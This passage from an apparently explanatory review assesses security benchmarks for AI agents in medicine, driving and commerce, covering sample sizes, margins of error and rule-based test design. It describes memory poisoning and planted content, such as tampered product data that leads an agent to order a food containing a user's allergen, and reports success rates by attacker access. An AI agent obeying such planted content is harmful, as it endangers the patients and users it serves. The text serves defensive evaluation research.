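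General benchmarks can reveal such conditions too. Sakib, Haque and colleagues showed this by moving one piece of text and keeping everything else the same. A hospital may learn less from a domain test that runs one attack in one configuration than from a general test that varies the conditions carefully.

### Small tests, older models and different measures

Several of the domain tests are small. The main AgentPoison tests used 100 requests for EHRAgent and 250 for Agent-Driver, EICU-AC has 316 examples, and MPIB's main results come from 131 attacks. For an observed rate p in n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

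1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

AgentPoison's 58.3% result on EHRAgent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a five-point difference between two defences in such a test could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o's 47.7% on AgentDojo's 629 cases has a margin of error of about 4 points. The real uncertainty is greater because the cases reuse 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. RoboDriveBench's effective sample is also smaller than its 5,689 frames, because they come from 250 scenes and neighbouring frames of the same street are far from independent.

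Many of the results also come from old models. AgentPoison used GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, FuncPoison's main results use GPT-3.5, and MINJA's results on patient records use GPT-4. The EICU-AC comparison used GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3. Newer models haven't necessarily solved these problems, since AgentPoison still succeeded in many cases when Liu, Liang and colleagues reran it on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models, so these reruns don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do. MPIB did include GPT-5.5, but as a chat model without tools, so it couldn't have placed a dangerous order.

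EHRAgent and Agent-Driver are also research prototypes. Normal safeguards such as logins and permissions may make some attacks harder in practice than in the tests. But a commercial system has more connections to outside services, and each could give an attacker another way in.

Success rates from different domain tests shouldn't be ranked or averaged, because the studies count different outcomes as success. These include reasoning about the wrong patient, a deletion command in an agent's code and a path that strays too far from the human driver's. General benchmarks have the same problem, and Baek and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from those benchmarks. They also found that only seven of 22 attack studies with public materials tested any defence.

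### Building tests from a deployment's own rules

Risky-Bench offers a more systematic way to build such tests. Zheng and colleagues start with broad principles, such as protecting the user's interests, and turn them into specific rules for the agent's job. They then take an ordinary task T and alter it with an attack method M that is meant to make the agent break a rule R:

Tₛ = f(R, M)(T)

Here Tₛ is the finished test and f is a set of written instructions for making the change. In one example, a user with an allergy asks the agent to order food, and the attacker has tampered with the product information. The agent has information about the allergy but orders a product containing the allergen. A check for stolen data or money would miss this harm.

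Zheng and colleagues applied the method to food delivery, services in shops and restaurants, and online travel booking. They wrote 15 rules and made 750 tests, 50 for each of five attack routes in each field. GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had broken the rule. Two people checked each judgement and corrected fewer than 5% of them.

The seven agents had average attack success rates between 25% and 60%. These averages combine results for attackers with very different access, from a customer who can only type requests to someone who can rewrite the agent's standing instructions. In the shop and restaurant tests, attacks through outside information such as product descriptions succeeded 16% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% against Gemini 3 Flash. Success rates exceeded 80% against several agents when the attacker controlled tool replies or the agent's instructions. For a hospital,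 the relevant rate is the one for the access it expects an attacker to have.

The same method could work for records and driving, although Zheng and colleagues didn't test either. A hospital could start with the rule that the agent must not order a drug if the patient has a recorded allergy to it. It could then plant a false recommendation in a referral letter for an ordinary prescribing task and check the record system for the order. PhysicianBench checks records this way, but without an attacker. A carmaker could start with the rule that the car must brake for a pedestrian regardless of any sign, and run the test in a simulator where other road users can react.

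The quality of such tests would depend heavily on who writes the rules. EICU-AC's rules, for example, wrongly bar nurses from seeing any diagnoses. Clinicians would need to write the rules and judge how serious each violation is. Simulated systems like those in DTap could help with scoring by showing what the agent changed.

Baek and colleagues recommend that researchers report the model version, the agent's permissions, the initial contents of its memory, and the attacker's access and budget. They also recommend tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence. Reporting initial memory is especially important for health-record agents because, in the retest by Sunil and colleagues, a handful of correct records in memory sharply reduced attack success.
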